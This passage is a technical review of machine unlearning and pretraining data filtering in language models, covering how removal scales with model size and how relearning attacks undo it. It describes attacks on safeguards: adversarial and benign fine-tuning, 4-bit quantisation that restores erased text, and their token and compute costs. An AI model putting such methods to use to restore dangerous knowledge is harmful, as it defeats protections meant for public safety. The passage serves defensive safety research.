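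Krishnan and colleagues tested the unlearning by asking the question directly and by giving the model the opening of a biography, up to the attribute, to complete. As the models got larger, unlearning suppressed the direct answers more effectively but left more of the completions intact. They conclude that complete erasure gets harder with size.

Part of the gap between the formats arises because unlearning damaged the model's general ability to answer questions. In the 20M model, unlearning also lowered the score on questions about people outside the forget and retain sets by 25%, while completions of their biographies got only 10% worse. Some of the lost answers about the target people may therefore reflect this damage.

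The training settings also differed between sizes. Krishnan and colleagues searched for settings that worked well and chose a learning rate of 0.0002 and a retain weight of 20 for the 20M and 50M models, and 0.00008 and 25 for the 124M and 210M models. Smaller steps and a heavier retain weight should change a network less, which could leave more of the biographies intact regardless of the network's size. Models that share the same settings differ in size by a factor of 2.5 at most.

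### Facts that appear more often are harder to remove

The same experiment gives good evidence that frequency matters. For one sixth of the people, the training data contained ten times as many biographies, with the same facts in new wording. After the 20M model unlearned employers, answers fell well below 20% for both groups, but completions stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent group. Frequent facts were harder to remove at every model size. Since the researchers chose the facts at random, the groups should differ only in frequency.

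Krishnan and colleagues looked for the same effect in OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public. They counted how often a country and its capital appear within 200 tokens of each other. The median count was 4,897 in the rarest third of the pairs and about 1.7 million in the most common third. Common facts were harder to unlearn than rare ones for capitals, book authors and a mixed set of Wikipedia facts. Frequency may not be the whole explanation, because a model has probably learned far more about Paris than about Majuro, and some of that knowledge may help it recover the answer.

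All four GPT-2 models were trained on the same biographies, so the series cannot show what happens when data grows along with model size. Developers usually train larger models on more text, in which the same fact tends to appear more often. This repetition could make unlearning harder at frontier scale even if size alone had no effect.

The OLMo results also depend heavily on the choice of test. In one test, the model wrote an answer to a reworded question. The other test gave it a question together with its answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. For common facts, the written answers sometimes got much worse, but the true/false score never fell below 99%, so the model could still recognise correct answers that it no longer produced. Similarly, in tests of general ability, scores on written answers dropped, but scores on two benchmarks that compare the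 probabilities of given options did not.

Krishnan and colleagues found that the gap between two prompt formats grows with model size in the GPT-2 series. They say that this mismatch between probability and generation gets worse with size, but their GPT-2 comparison is between two kinds of generated text, answers and completions, and they ran the true/false test only on OLMo. We don't yet know whether larger models are also more likely to recognise facts that they no longer state.

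### A flat score and what lies under it

Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on TOFU, the benchmark of questions about invented authors, then unlearned a tenth of the data. They scored answers to the original questions and to reworded ones by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. For each score $s$, they fitted a power law in the number of parameters $N$, $s(N)=CN^{\alpha}$.

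They used SimNPO and a new method, Margin Self-Correction (MASC). For each token $y$ of a forgotten answer, MASC compares the model's raw score $z_y$ for that token with the combined score of a set $S$ of the likeliest alternatives, ten of them on TOFU:

$$m = z_y-\log\sum_{v\in S}e^{z_v}.$$

Training lowers $m$ wherever the original token still clearly beats the alternatives, and stops once the share of such tokens is small enough. The table lists the fitted exponents.

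| Measure | Before unlearning | After SimNPO | After MASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 0.269 | −0.004 | 0.018 |
| Reworded questions | 0.111 | 0.019 | −0.041 |
| Retain utility | not reported | 0.149 | 0.157 |

The fits imply that, before unlearning, going from 0.5B to 7B roughly doubles the score on the original questions and raises the score on reworded ones by about a third. After unlearning, both scores are almost the same at every model size.

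Some of these exponents are very uncertain because each was fitted to only four model sizes. For MASC on reworded questions, the 95% confidence interval calculated from the published fit runs from about −0.21 to 0.13. That includes the 0.111 measured before unlearning, so the data can't rule out that the original trend survived. For SimNPO on the original questions, the interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.01, which is much better evidence of a flat trend.

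MASC's stopping rule is also part of the reason its scores are flat across model sizes. On TOFU, it stops when no more than 47.5% of tokens have a probability above 0.7 relative to the ten alternatives. In a 20-token answer that meets this limit, at least 11 tokens have a probability of 0.7 or less. A model of any size therefore produces the exact answer with a probability of at most $0.7^{11}$, or about 2%. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because SimNPO has no such rule and its scores are also flat.

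A flat score is also hard to interpret, because ROUGE-L counts matches on ordinary words. A model that was never trained on facts about an author can still produce a sentence that shares many words with the correct answer, and larger models are better at this. The next table compares the models' scores before any training on TOFU data with the scores the fitted power laws give after unlearning.

| Questions and stage | 0.5B | 7B |
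|---|---|---|
| Original, before any TOFU training | 0.198 | 0.425 |
| Original, after SimNPO | 0.381 | 0.377 |
| Original, after MASC | 0.388 | 0.407 |
| Reworded, before any TOFU training | 0.198 | 0.405 |
| Reworded, after SimNPO | 0.332 | 0.349 |
| Reworded, after MASC | 0.324 | 0.290 |

At 7B, the unlearned models score no better than a model that was never trained on the authors, but at 0.5B they score almost 0.2 higher on the original questions. Taken at face value, these results mean the larger models forgot more completely, a trend the flat score doesn't show.

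That conclusion is premature, because the right comparison is a model fine-tuned only on the retained authors, which would have learned the style of the answers but not the forgotten facts. Learning the style would probably help the 0.5B model most, since it has the most to learn. Di Gennaro and colleagues report such a model only for Llama-2-7B, where it scores 0.40 on the forgotten questions. The 7B Qwen models therefore score about what a model without the knowledge should, but there is no way to tell whether the smaller ones do.

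Similarly, without the values from before unlearning, the rise in retain utility does not show that unlearning did less damage to larger models. The fits imply that utility after unlearning is about 50% higher at 7B than at 0.5B, but the larger models had learned TOFU better and presumably started with higher utility.

Ordinary fine-tuning provides better evidence for that. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) measured how much fine-tuning raises a model's loss on pretraining text, and found the largest increases in small models fine-tuned on large datasets. It attributes this to limited capacity, since a small model has to give up more of its parameters to the new data. The trend is clearer than in the benchmark comparisons in *CapTrack* and *RL's Razor*, perhaps because loss is a more sensitive measure.

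### Do the two findings conflict?

The GPT-2 models learned the biographies while training from scratch, whereas the Qwen models learned TOFU in a short round of fine-tuning just before unlearning. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested how much this difference matters in two models that take images as well as text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They paired real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and used fine-tuning to teach the models the invented half of each pair. Under NPO with identical settings, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first epoch, while the pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly.

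Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. If fine-tuning added the knowledge, restoring the earlier parameters removes it without harming anything the model knew before. They prove that removing pretrained knowledge must harm some of the model's other knowledge, under assumptions about how the two overlap. The argument about fine-tuned knowledge applies only loosely to TOFU, where restoring the earlier parameters would also erase the retained authors, because the same fine-tuning added them. Still, the experiment by Chew and colleagues makes it likely that Di Gennaro and colleagues had an easier task at every size. Chew and colleagues did not vary size within a model family, so their results don't show whether pretrained knowledge becomes harder to remove as models grow.

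The tests also differed. Reworded questions are close to what the model saw during unlearning, whereas biographies are the format in which the GPT-2 models first learned the facts, and one that unlearning never used. TOFU has no equivalent, because models learn its facts as questions and answers. Di Gennaro and colleagues could therefore have found that larger models retained no more of the facts than smaller ones, even if a test like the biographies would have shown a clear increase.

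Both findings may occur because a larger model changes less on text that differs from the examples used to unlearn. This would look like higher retain utility when the text concerns something the model should keep, and like failed unlearning when the text states a forgotten fact in another format. Testing this hypothesis would take a series of pretrained models of different sizes, with settings tuned for each, and tests of both forgotten facts in another format and unrelated abilities.

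The gap between formats in a larger model also depends on the unlearning method. Chew and colleagues applied RMU to LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten concepts. Accuracy fell from 74.9% to 4.5% when the question included a picture of the concept, but only from 79.9% to 74.1% with text alone. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set lowered accuracy to 4.3% with pictures and to zero with text alone, but it also lowered accuracy on picture questions about retained concepts from 72.3% to 48.5%.

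Finally, the two studies cover model sizes that don't overlap. The largest GPT-2 model has 210 million parameters and the smallest Qwen model has 500 million, so a trend could hold in one range and disappear in the other. The Qwen models had also gone through broad pretraining, while the GPT-2 models were trained only on invented biographies and questions about them. Even if the studies had used identical methods, it would be unclear whether a difference in results came from size or from the Qwen models' broader training.

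### What a score straight after unlearning can miss

Multiple-choice tests, including WMDP, can also overstate success because, as Fan and colleagues found, they miss much of what happens when a model writes its own answers. NPO and related methods often break the model's writing on forgotten topics altogether, which can't be detected by only comparing the probabilities of four options. Methods that act on activations, such as RMU, preserved the writing better. A trend in multiple-choice accuracy across model sizes could therefore reflect both real forgetting and a general breakdown that affects some sizes more than others.

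Even a score of zero on written text can be misleading. Di Gennaro and colleagues applied SimNPO to a 7B model trained on the Harry Potter books, and its score for reproducing the text fell from 99.7 to 0. When they stored the unlearned model's weights at 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory, the score rose back to 71.3 without new training or access to the books. The MASC model's score stayed at about 0.9. They ran this check at only one model size, so the result doesn't show whether larger models are more or less prone to this recovery.

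Neither of the two size series included a relearning test, which can distinguish methods that look alike at first. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li and colleagues found that RMU's score on forgotten TOFU questions rose from 14.0 to 88.0 after fine-tuning on a tenth of them, while NPO's went from 18.3 to 18.2.

### Comparisons above 7B

Two studies have compared 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA, with mixed results. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found that as the forget set grew, the 13B model's general performance stayed fairly level while the 7B model's dropped. The paper suggests that redundant parameters absorb the damage, but this is an inference from the performance curves.

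*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting. Gradient ascent barely affected LLaVA-7B, which still scored 97.6% on the forget set. The 13B model fell to 54.8%, but its score on the retain set also fell, to 66.5%. In another comparison, both sizes scored 42.4% on the forget set, but two other measures of what remained about the person were higher for the 13B model than the 7B (21.8% versus 11.8%, and 31.1% versus 13.3%). Qwen3-VL-8B forgot more than the 4B version but scored only 64.0% on the retain set, compared with 93.7% for the 4B.

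Differences like these may have more to do with settings such as the learning rate than with model size. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chew and colleagues found clear differences in both directions: RMU beat a form of gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.00001 but lost to it at 0.00005. Using one learning rate for every model could easily produce a false trend with model size.

The MUSE News benchmark tests whether models forget a set of BBC articles. Di Gennaro and colleagues ran gradient ascent with a retain loss on Llama-2-7B, and the model still scored 34.4 on questions about the retained articles. In *UCD*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) ran the same kind of method on Llama-2-13B, and the score fell to zero. It is more likely that settings that worked at 7B were too aggressive at 13B than that the larger model is far more fragile.

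Suriyakumar and colleagues also report one of the few unlearning results at 70B, but their method leaves the weights of the large model alone. It uses two smaller helper models, one fine-tuned on the forget set ($A_f$) and one on the retain set ($A_r$). Each time the large model $P$ predicts a token $y$ after a context $x$, the method adjusts its score to

$$\log P(y\mid x)-\alpha\left[\log A_f(y\mid x)-\log A_r(y\mid x)\right].$$

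A token that only the forget-set helper favours becomes less likely. Where the helpers agree, nothing changes.

Llama-2-70B, adjusted with 13B helpers, came close to a retrained model at forgetting a tenth of TOFU, and its utility was about 62%, compared with 45% for the retrained model. Fine-tuning the helpers took two 48 GB GPUs. NPO ran out of memory on eight 141 GB GPUs, so Suriyakumar and colleagues could not compare the two methods at 70B. Such memory limits are one reason so few unlearning results exist at that size.

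The method relies on a kind of transfer between model sizes. Suriyakumar and colleagues show that it would reproduce the retrained model exactly if the difference between the two helpers were proportional to the difference between the large model trained with and without the forget set. The 70B result suggests that this holds well enough for a few hundred facts about invented authors, which fine-tuning had only just added. It is much less clear that a 13B helper could stand in for a 70B model on dangerous knowledge, since the larger model may contain knowledge that the helper lacks.

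The adjustment also requires the developer to control how the model runs, so it can't protect an open-weight model, which anyone could run without the helpers.

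## Do larger models relearn removed knowledge faster?

Two studies have run relearning tests on series of models that differ mainly in size, both using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford compared RMU with several ways of filtering medical text out of the pretraining data, in models of 61M to 1.8B parameters. Glarou and Jaggi compared RMU, filtering and their own method, DETER, in models of 113M to 1.03B. Whether larger models relearn faster depends on how relearning is measured. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the number of tokens needed to undo RMU barely changes with model size, so relearning takes a smaller share of pretraining in a larger model, but more compute. Some interventions during pretraining are much harder to undo than RMU, but at these sizes an attacker can undo any of them with little compute.

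### Filtering medicine out of the training data

Rathi and Radford pretrained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They trained one series of models on all of it. For another, they used a classifier to find medical documents and deleted them. They also filtered individual tokens in two ways. Loss masking leaves medical words in the text but never trains the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

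They express the effect as a compute slowdown, $C_f/C_b$, where $C_f$ is the compute a filtered model used and $C_b$ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. At 1.8B parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal, and both figures grew with model size.

Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count, and a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. On medical text, the 1.8B model with token removal was roughly as good as a 22M-parameter model trained on unfiltered data, and the one with document filtering was roughly as good as a 330M-parameter one. The smallest model in the series has 61M parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to come from extrapolating the unfiltered curve below that size.

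The 1.8B models with token filtering also scored around chance on two medical exams, while doing slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. But in models of up to 521M parameters, filtering was only about a tenth as effective when it started 40% of the way through training, and even a small rate of random labelling errors reduced the slowdown considerably. Rathi and Radford also warn that the size trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn medicine from the few examples that the filter misses.

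To simulate an attacker, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical articles from PubMed until its loss on other PubMed text matched that of the unfiltered model. At 1.8B parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and token removal 13 times as many. In pretraining, the slowdown from token removal was more than 200 times that from document filtering, but under fine-tuning, token removal took only about nine times as many tokens to undo. This is probably because the attacker's data is all medical and the model has already learned the language and much of the neighbouring science.

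The attack undid RMU fastest, even though RMU had looked by far the strongest beforehand. In the runs that Rathi and Radford plot, the RMU model started with a loss of 10.73 on medical text. That is about three times the loss after token removal and close to the 11.5 that comes from guessing uniformly among the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

The training needed to undo each method, as a share of pretraining, fell as models grew, and it fell fastest for RMU. Rathi and Radford conclude that the gap between RMU and filtering will widen at larger sizes. That may be right, but they used the same RMU settings at every size, which could explain part of the trend.

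Rathi and Radford kept the length of RMU's random target vector at $c=20$ for every model size. They also adjusted learning rates across sizes using a scheme that aims to keep the typical entry of an activation vector constant as the network gets wider. If the scheme worked as intended, the length of the activation vector grew with the square root of the width, or by a factor of 2.1 from the narrowest model (448 entries) to the widest (2,048). The random target would then be less than half as long, relative to the activations, in the widest model as in the narrowest. Glarou and Jaggi scaled the target to the activations and searched for good settings at each size. Their best retain weight was 125 at 113M parameters and 1 at 1.03B, whereas Rathi and Radford used 100 at every size.

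### Tokens, compute and share of pretraining

Whether larger models relearn faster depends on the measure, as Glarou and Jaggi's results for RMU show. Undoing RMU took 0.17 million fine-tuning tokens at 113M parameters and 0.15 million at 1,030M. A model with $N$ parameters had about $20N$ tokens of pretraining, so $T$ fine-tuning tokens equal a share $T/(20N)$ of pretraining, which was about ten times smaller for the larger model. By the usual rule of thumb, the attack took $6NT$ operations, about eight times more for the larger model.

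| Cost of undoing RMU | 113M | 1,030M | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning tokens | 0.17M | 0.15M | 12% lower |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 0.0075% | 0.00073% | 10 times lower |
| Compute (operations) | $1.2\times10^{14}$ | $9.3\times10^{14}$ | 8 times higher |

In the same pair of attacks, relearning can appear slightly easier, ten times easier, or eight times harder in the larger model, depending on the measure. The 12% drop in tokens is probably not meaningful, because it amounts to 0.02 million tokens and a single step of the attack used 0.04 million.

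More generally, if $T$ grows in proportion to $N^a$, the share of pretraining changes as $N^{a-1}$ and the compute as $N^{a+1}$. The share falls unless the fine-tuning tokens grow at least as fast as the model, which is a hard standard to meet. DETER had the best results in either study, and the tokens needed for relearning rose from 0.39 to 2.09 million. But the model grew faster, so their share of pretraining fell from 0.017% to 0.010%. The measure that Rathi and Radford plot can therefore slope downward even if an attacker needs more data and more compute to remove the safeguard at every step up in size.

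The number of training tokens matters most to an attacker who has trouble finding data. That may well be the usual case for dangerous knowledge, since useful texts are scarce and writing new ones takes expertise. The number also matters to anyone using a commercial fine-tuning service that charges by the token.

Compute matters to an attacker who rents or owns the hardware, but the amounts here are tiny. One data-centre GPU, at a reasonable rate of $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, can undo RMU on the 1,030M model in about two seconds. If 0.15 million tokens were still enough at a trillion parameters, which nobody has tested, the arithmetic would take the same GPU under 40 minutes. Fitting the model into memory would be a much bigger obstacle.

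An attacker's cost depends on the total compute that tampering takes, not on its share of pretraining compute. The share is useful for comparing tampering with training a model from scratch, which matters to a government or company that could afford either. Developers can also use it to see how little of the original training effort is enough to undo a safeguard.

All three measures count only the fastest attack that Glarou and Jaggi tried on each model. A real attacker would also spend compute on the failed runs. Twenty attempts take about twenty times as much compute as one, but they can all use the same data.

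### Suppressing medicine during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained on FineWeb-Edu. They removed the documents with the highest medical scores until they had cut 20% of the tokens, and used the most medical quarter of the removed text as a forget set. In DETER, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on this set after every 50 ordinary training steps, at five times the current learning rate (three times at 1.03B). This adds about 2% to pretraining compute. They used the same attack as Rathi and Radford, and the same criterion for when it was complete. The table shows how many million tokens the attack needed, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

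| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering + RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The number of tokens needed to undo DETER rose 5.4-fold. It went from about 3 times the number needed to undo document filtering to about 20 times, partly because document filtering became slightly easier to undo. For RMU, the ratio to document filtering stayed between 1.34 and 1.47, with no trend.

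The timing of the gradient ascent seems to matter far more than the loss. Glarou and Jaggi also ran gradient ascent on the same documents after pretraining a 521M-parameter model, with a penalty for changing its predictions on other text. This multiplied the training needed for relearning by 1.06, compared with 13.5 for the same loss during pretraining.

They also found another case in which a much larger initial effect barely changed how hard relearning was. Optimisers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients to shape each update. When ordinary training and suppression shared one set of averages, a 113M model's loss on PubMed text was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's. With separate averages, it was only 0.47 above. Yet relearning took almost the same effort, at 1.62 and 1.66 times that needed after document filtering. Sharing the averages also ruined the model's predictions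 on biology papers.

### Does suppression become more selective?

Of the subjects the models were supposed to keep, biology is the closest to medicine. Document filtering alone raised the loss on biology questions by 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the model. DETER added another 0.52 at 113M, 0.43 and 0.30 at the two middle sizes, and 0.15 at 1.03B. It added between 2.5 and 3.5 to the loss on medical questions at every size, without the same decline. RMU added more to the biology loss at the largest size (0.69) than at the smallest (0.47). DETER's gentler suppression setting at 1.03B may explain some of the drop from 0.30 to 0.15, but its effect on biology also shrank across the three smaller models, which share a setting.

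This is some of the best evidence that entanglement falls as models get larger, at least for an intervention during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training a model has not yet separated the features it uses for medicine from those it uses for everything else, so gradient ascent damages both. Larger models may separate these features earlier.

They tested this by varying when suppression starts while keeping the number of suppression steps fixed. Relearning always took more training when suppression started 60% of the way through pretraining than when it started at the beginning. At 521M parameters, though, starting at the beginning kept 85% of the benefit (relearning took 13.5 times as much training as after document filtering, against 16.0 times for the later start) and raised the loss on biology questions by only 0.70 instead of 1.02.

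The results for smaller models only partly fit the hypothesis. The advantage of an early start for biology grows with model size, from 0.17 to 0.23 to 0.32. But the share of the benefit that an early start keeps shows no trend, at 83% for the 113M model, 60% for 224M and 85% for 521M. Glarou and Jaggi did not examine the models' internal features, so the separation remains a guess.

A further experiment varied the strength of suppression at three model sizes. Stronger suppression at first made the removed knowledge harder to relearn, then mostly damaged general ability. For the same loss of general ability, the knowledge was harder to restore by fine-tuning in larger models, and the maximum difficulty of relearning was also higher.

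### What the attacker has at the end

Relearning took at most 2.09 million tokens in the study, which is about 1.5 million words of text, or 51 fine-tuning steps. That is 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens. The attacks defeated every method within their budget, and Glarou and Jaggi say these budgets are small in absolute terms.

But the threshold for counting knowledge as restored may also be too easy to reach. The unfiltered model learned medicine from web pages, while the attacker trains the filtered model on PubMed articles and then measures its loss on PubMed articles. Some of the improvement must come from learning the style of scientific papers, which requires no medical knowledge. At 521M parameters, the document-filtered model's loss on medical questions started 1.37 above the unfiltered model's. By the time its PubMed loss had caught up, that gap had grown to 1.54, so the test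 counted the knowledge as restored even though the model had become slightly worse on the medical questions.

When PubMed loss caught up, the RMU model's gap on medical questions had shrunk from 5.35 to 1.63, close to that of document filtering alone, so RMU was contributing almost nothing by then. DETER's gap was still 2.32, and token filtering's was 2.34. For every method, an attacker who wanted correct answers would need more fine-tuning than the table above implies. Rathi and Radford's relearning test also stops when loss catches up, so it probably understates the fine-tuning needed too.

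These results also come from only one pretraining run per model size. The three runs behind each average repeat only the fine-tuning, with its data in a different order, so they don't show how much the result would change if pretraining started from different random weights. The jump in DETER's cost between 224M and 521M could partly be due to chance.

### Why RMU ranks differently in the two studies

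RMU took fewer tokens to undo than document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest models, but always took more in Glarou and Jaggi's. The results are compatible because RMU started from different models. Glarou and Jaggi applied it on top of document filtering, so their attacker had to undo RMU and also teach the model what filtering had left out. Rathi and Radford don't specify their starting model, but it was almost certainly the unfiltered one, because they treat RMU as an alternative to filtering. That model had learned medicine in full, so undoing RMU was enough to recover the knowledge.

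At each of Glarou and Jaggi's four model sizes, undoing document filtering plus RMU takes 0.04 or 0.05 million more tokens than undoing filtering alone, or about one fine-tuning step. Both studies therefore fit the same ordering, in which RMU alone takes the least fine-tuning to undo, document filtering takes more, and the two together take slightly more than filtering alone.

RMU's steady factor of 1.4 is weak evidence of how unlearning scales for a developer who has already trained a model on everything, because the models it was measured on never had most of the medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford's setup is closer to that developer's situation, and there RMU became less effective relative to filtering as models grew, though the doubt about RMU's fixed settings still applies.

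The studies also differ on how much token filtering adds to document filtering. The factor was about nine for Rathi and Radford at 1.8B and 2.2 for Glarou and Jaggi at 1.03B. Glarou and Jaggi used a stricter document filter, which leaves less for token filtering to improve on. They set it to catch 99% of medical documents, which also removed many others, and calculate that choosing the threshold by Rathi and Radford's method would have let 15% of medical documents through. Glarou and Jaggi also hid more tokens at 1.03B than at the smaller sizes (20% instead of 15%), which may partly explain why token filtering had a larger effect at that size.

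### Relearning in 7B and 8B models

Tests on larger models also show that post-hoc unlearning is easy to undo. O'Brien and colleagues write that in earlier work such safeguards have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning. For example, *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single pass over 20 to 60 forget samples reversed NPO unlearning of the WMDP biology material in Zephyr-7B.

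Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object to measuring relearning by time or tokens without a reliable baseline, and start from a definition instead. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when the new weights give no clue to the answer. To estimate this, they fine-tune on 628 of the forgotten facts and test 157 others:

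$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}.$$

For knowledge from pretraining, Deeb and Roger found a recovery rate of at least 88% for each method they tried, as long as unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. The rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70% on questions with four options, a model that guesses at random still gets a recovery rate of 36%. In that case, correcting for guessing would lower the 88% to about 81%, which hardly changes the conclusion. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and found similar results with other models, but they did not compare sizes within a family.

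A model can also appear resistant because unlearning has broken it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten questions, and a variant of RMU regained 30. Some of the versions that regained little had collapsed in their general behaviour, so comparing resistance across model sizes also requires checking that each unlearned model still behaves normally.

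The amount of knowledge regained is also hard to compare across methods because they start from different levels of forgetting. To control for this, Xiao and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout unlearning and compared pairs that had forgotten equally and become similarly worse at general text prediction. The attacker still recovered less when unlearning targeted minor components.

Of the relearning tests on existing models discussed here, only the one in *BLADE* (2026) covers two sizes, 1B and 3B. It fine-tuned unlearned models on the TOFU data they had forgotten, which weakened the unlearning from both its own method and its closest rival. The two sizes differ only by a factor of three, and the models had learned the facts by fine-tuning, so the test gives little basis for inferring a trend.

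Developers could save compute by predicting relearning without running the attack. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scores how accessible forgotten knowledge remains inside a model. Models with higher scores needed fewer fine-tuning steps to recover that knowledge, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The score was a much weaker predictor of how much knowledge eventually came back (0.35). Developers could use it on models too large to attack repeatedly if it worked equally well at every size, but it is very uncertain whether it does.

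### Relearning from harmless text

An attacker may be able to recover removed knowledge without having any of the forgotten material. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on public text that was related to the test questions but did not answer them, a method they call benign relearning. An AI judge rated Zephyr-7B's answers to WMDP questions from 1 to 10. The original model scored 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent reduced the score to 1.67 and unlearning with NPO reduced it to 1, but benign relearning raised the scores to 5.2 and 5.08, respectively. The models were unlearned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, and Hu and colleagues found this kind of unlearning particularly easy to reverse.

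They explain the effect with an experiment on lists of first names. A Llama-2-7B model memorised lists in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, then unlearned them. The researchers retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in every test when the lists had contained it seven times, in 97% of tests with five repetitions, in 23% with three, and in none with one. Unlearning had made both names less likely but left the link between them in place.

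If the same holds for real knowledge, benign relearning might work better on larger models, whose training text usually repeats the same facts more often, though this is speculation. Hu and colleagues tested models from Phi-1.5 to Llama-3-8B, but they used different tasks for different models, so their results can't be compared across model sizes.

It is less clear how closely the new text must resemble the forgotten text. In the experiment with names, English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, lists of women's names did so 20% of the time, and gibberish 9%. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark whose relearning data varies in similarity to the forgotten text, also found that all of the data had some effect and that closer data worked better. Yoon and colleagues found that similar wording mattered more than a shared topic.

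*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory for this. Training on related text can revive an answer missing from that text, because the gradients of the two overlap. But the theory covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning, so it can't explain the WMDP results, where the knowledge came from pretraining.

Benign relearning has limits. When *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* fine-tuned unlearned models on ordinary Wikipedia text, their WMDP scores stayed well below those of the original models. Hu and colleagues easily got RMU models to answer multiple-choice questions about the forgotten material again, but could not get them to complete sentences about it.

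### Preparing a model for relearning

Developers can try to anticipate the attack while they unlearn. Fan, Jia and colleagues treat relearning as an adversary that shifts the weights by some $\delta$ no longer than $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

This resembles latent adversarial training, except that the adversary changes weights instead of activations. To first order, the worst shift points along the gradient, $\delta^*=\rho\,\nabla\ell_f/\|\nabla\ell_f\|$. Putting it back into the forget loss gives

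$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta^*)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|.$$

Training therefore penalises steep slopes in the forget loss. This is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Xiao and colleagues also tried. SAM was originally a way to help models generalise. Fan, Jia and colleagues found that it consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and MUSE.

A developer could not simply copy the bound $\rho$ from a small experiment to a larger model. With the Adam optimiser, an attacker's first step moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, so the total distance grows with the square root of the number of weights. At the same learning rate, one step in a 700B model covers ten times the distance of a step in a 7B model, so a value of $\rho$ that covers several attack steps at 7B might not cover even one at 700B. Attackers tend to use lower learning rates on larger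 models, which would offset some of this difference.

Layered unlearning, the staged method from Qian and colleagues, is meant to stop relearning from spreading between parts of the forget set. When they used it with RMU on Zephyr-7B, adding parts A, B and C in that order, the barrier worked in one direction. Fine-tuning on B brought back C but not A, while an attacker who had A could recover more of the other parts. Layered NPO-style unlearning gave a weaker but more even barrier.

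The protection depends on which data the attacker holds, which a developer can't control. It also depends on the data's format. Switching from test questions to raw text increased recovery by an average of 5% for ordinary RMU. It increased recovery by 10% for the layered version when the attacker had the later parts and wanted the earlier ones, which is the direction the barrier is supposed to block.

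In the toy classifier, relearning spread less between groups that overlapped less, regardless of the unlearning method. If larger models separate subjects more, as DETER's results for biology suggest, an attacker with data on one part of a forgotten subject should recover less of the rest, and would need broader data to recover all of it. But if larger models are also more sample-efficient, the attacker would recover more from the same narrow data. Running layered and ordinary unlearning on several sizes of one model family, with the forget set divided the same way each time, would show which effect is stronger.

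## Does keeping knowledge out during pretraining work at larger sizes?

In models of up to 1.8B parameters, filtering medical text out of the training data was harder to undo than post-hoc unlearning, and its effect grew with model size. O'Brien and colleagues also found filtering harder to undo than unlearning for biology at 6.9B. The largest model with a published before-and-after comparison for filtering is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has almost 3 trillion parameters. Its developer removed security material from the later stages of training, and the model kept most of its hacking ability. The difference probably has more to do with what was filtered than with model size. The smaller experiments mostly tested whether a model had learned particular facts, while hacking is a skill that a model can build from ordinary programming knowledge.

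### The documents a filter misses

Every filter misses some documents, and this may matter more in larger models. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point to work on data poisoning, where the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Suppose the same is true of dangerous knowledge, so that a model of any size picks it up from $K$ documents. If the corpus contains $D$ such documents, the filter must catch more than a share

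$$1-\frac{K}{D}$$

of them. With $K=1{,}000$, that is 90% for a corpus with 10,000 dangerous documents and 99.9% for one with a million. Larger models train on larger corpora, so the filter has to improve just to give the same protection.

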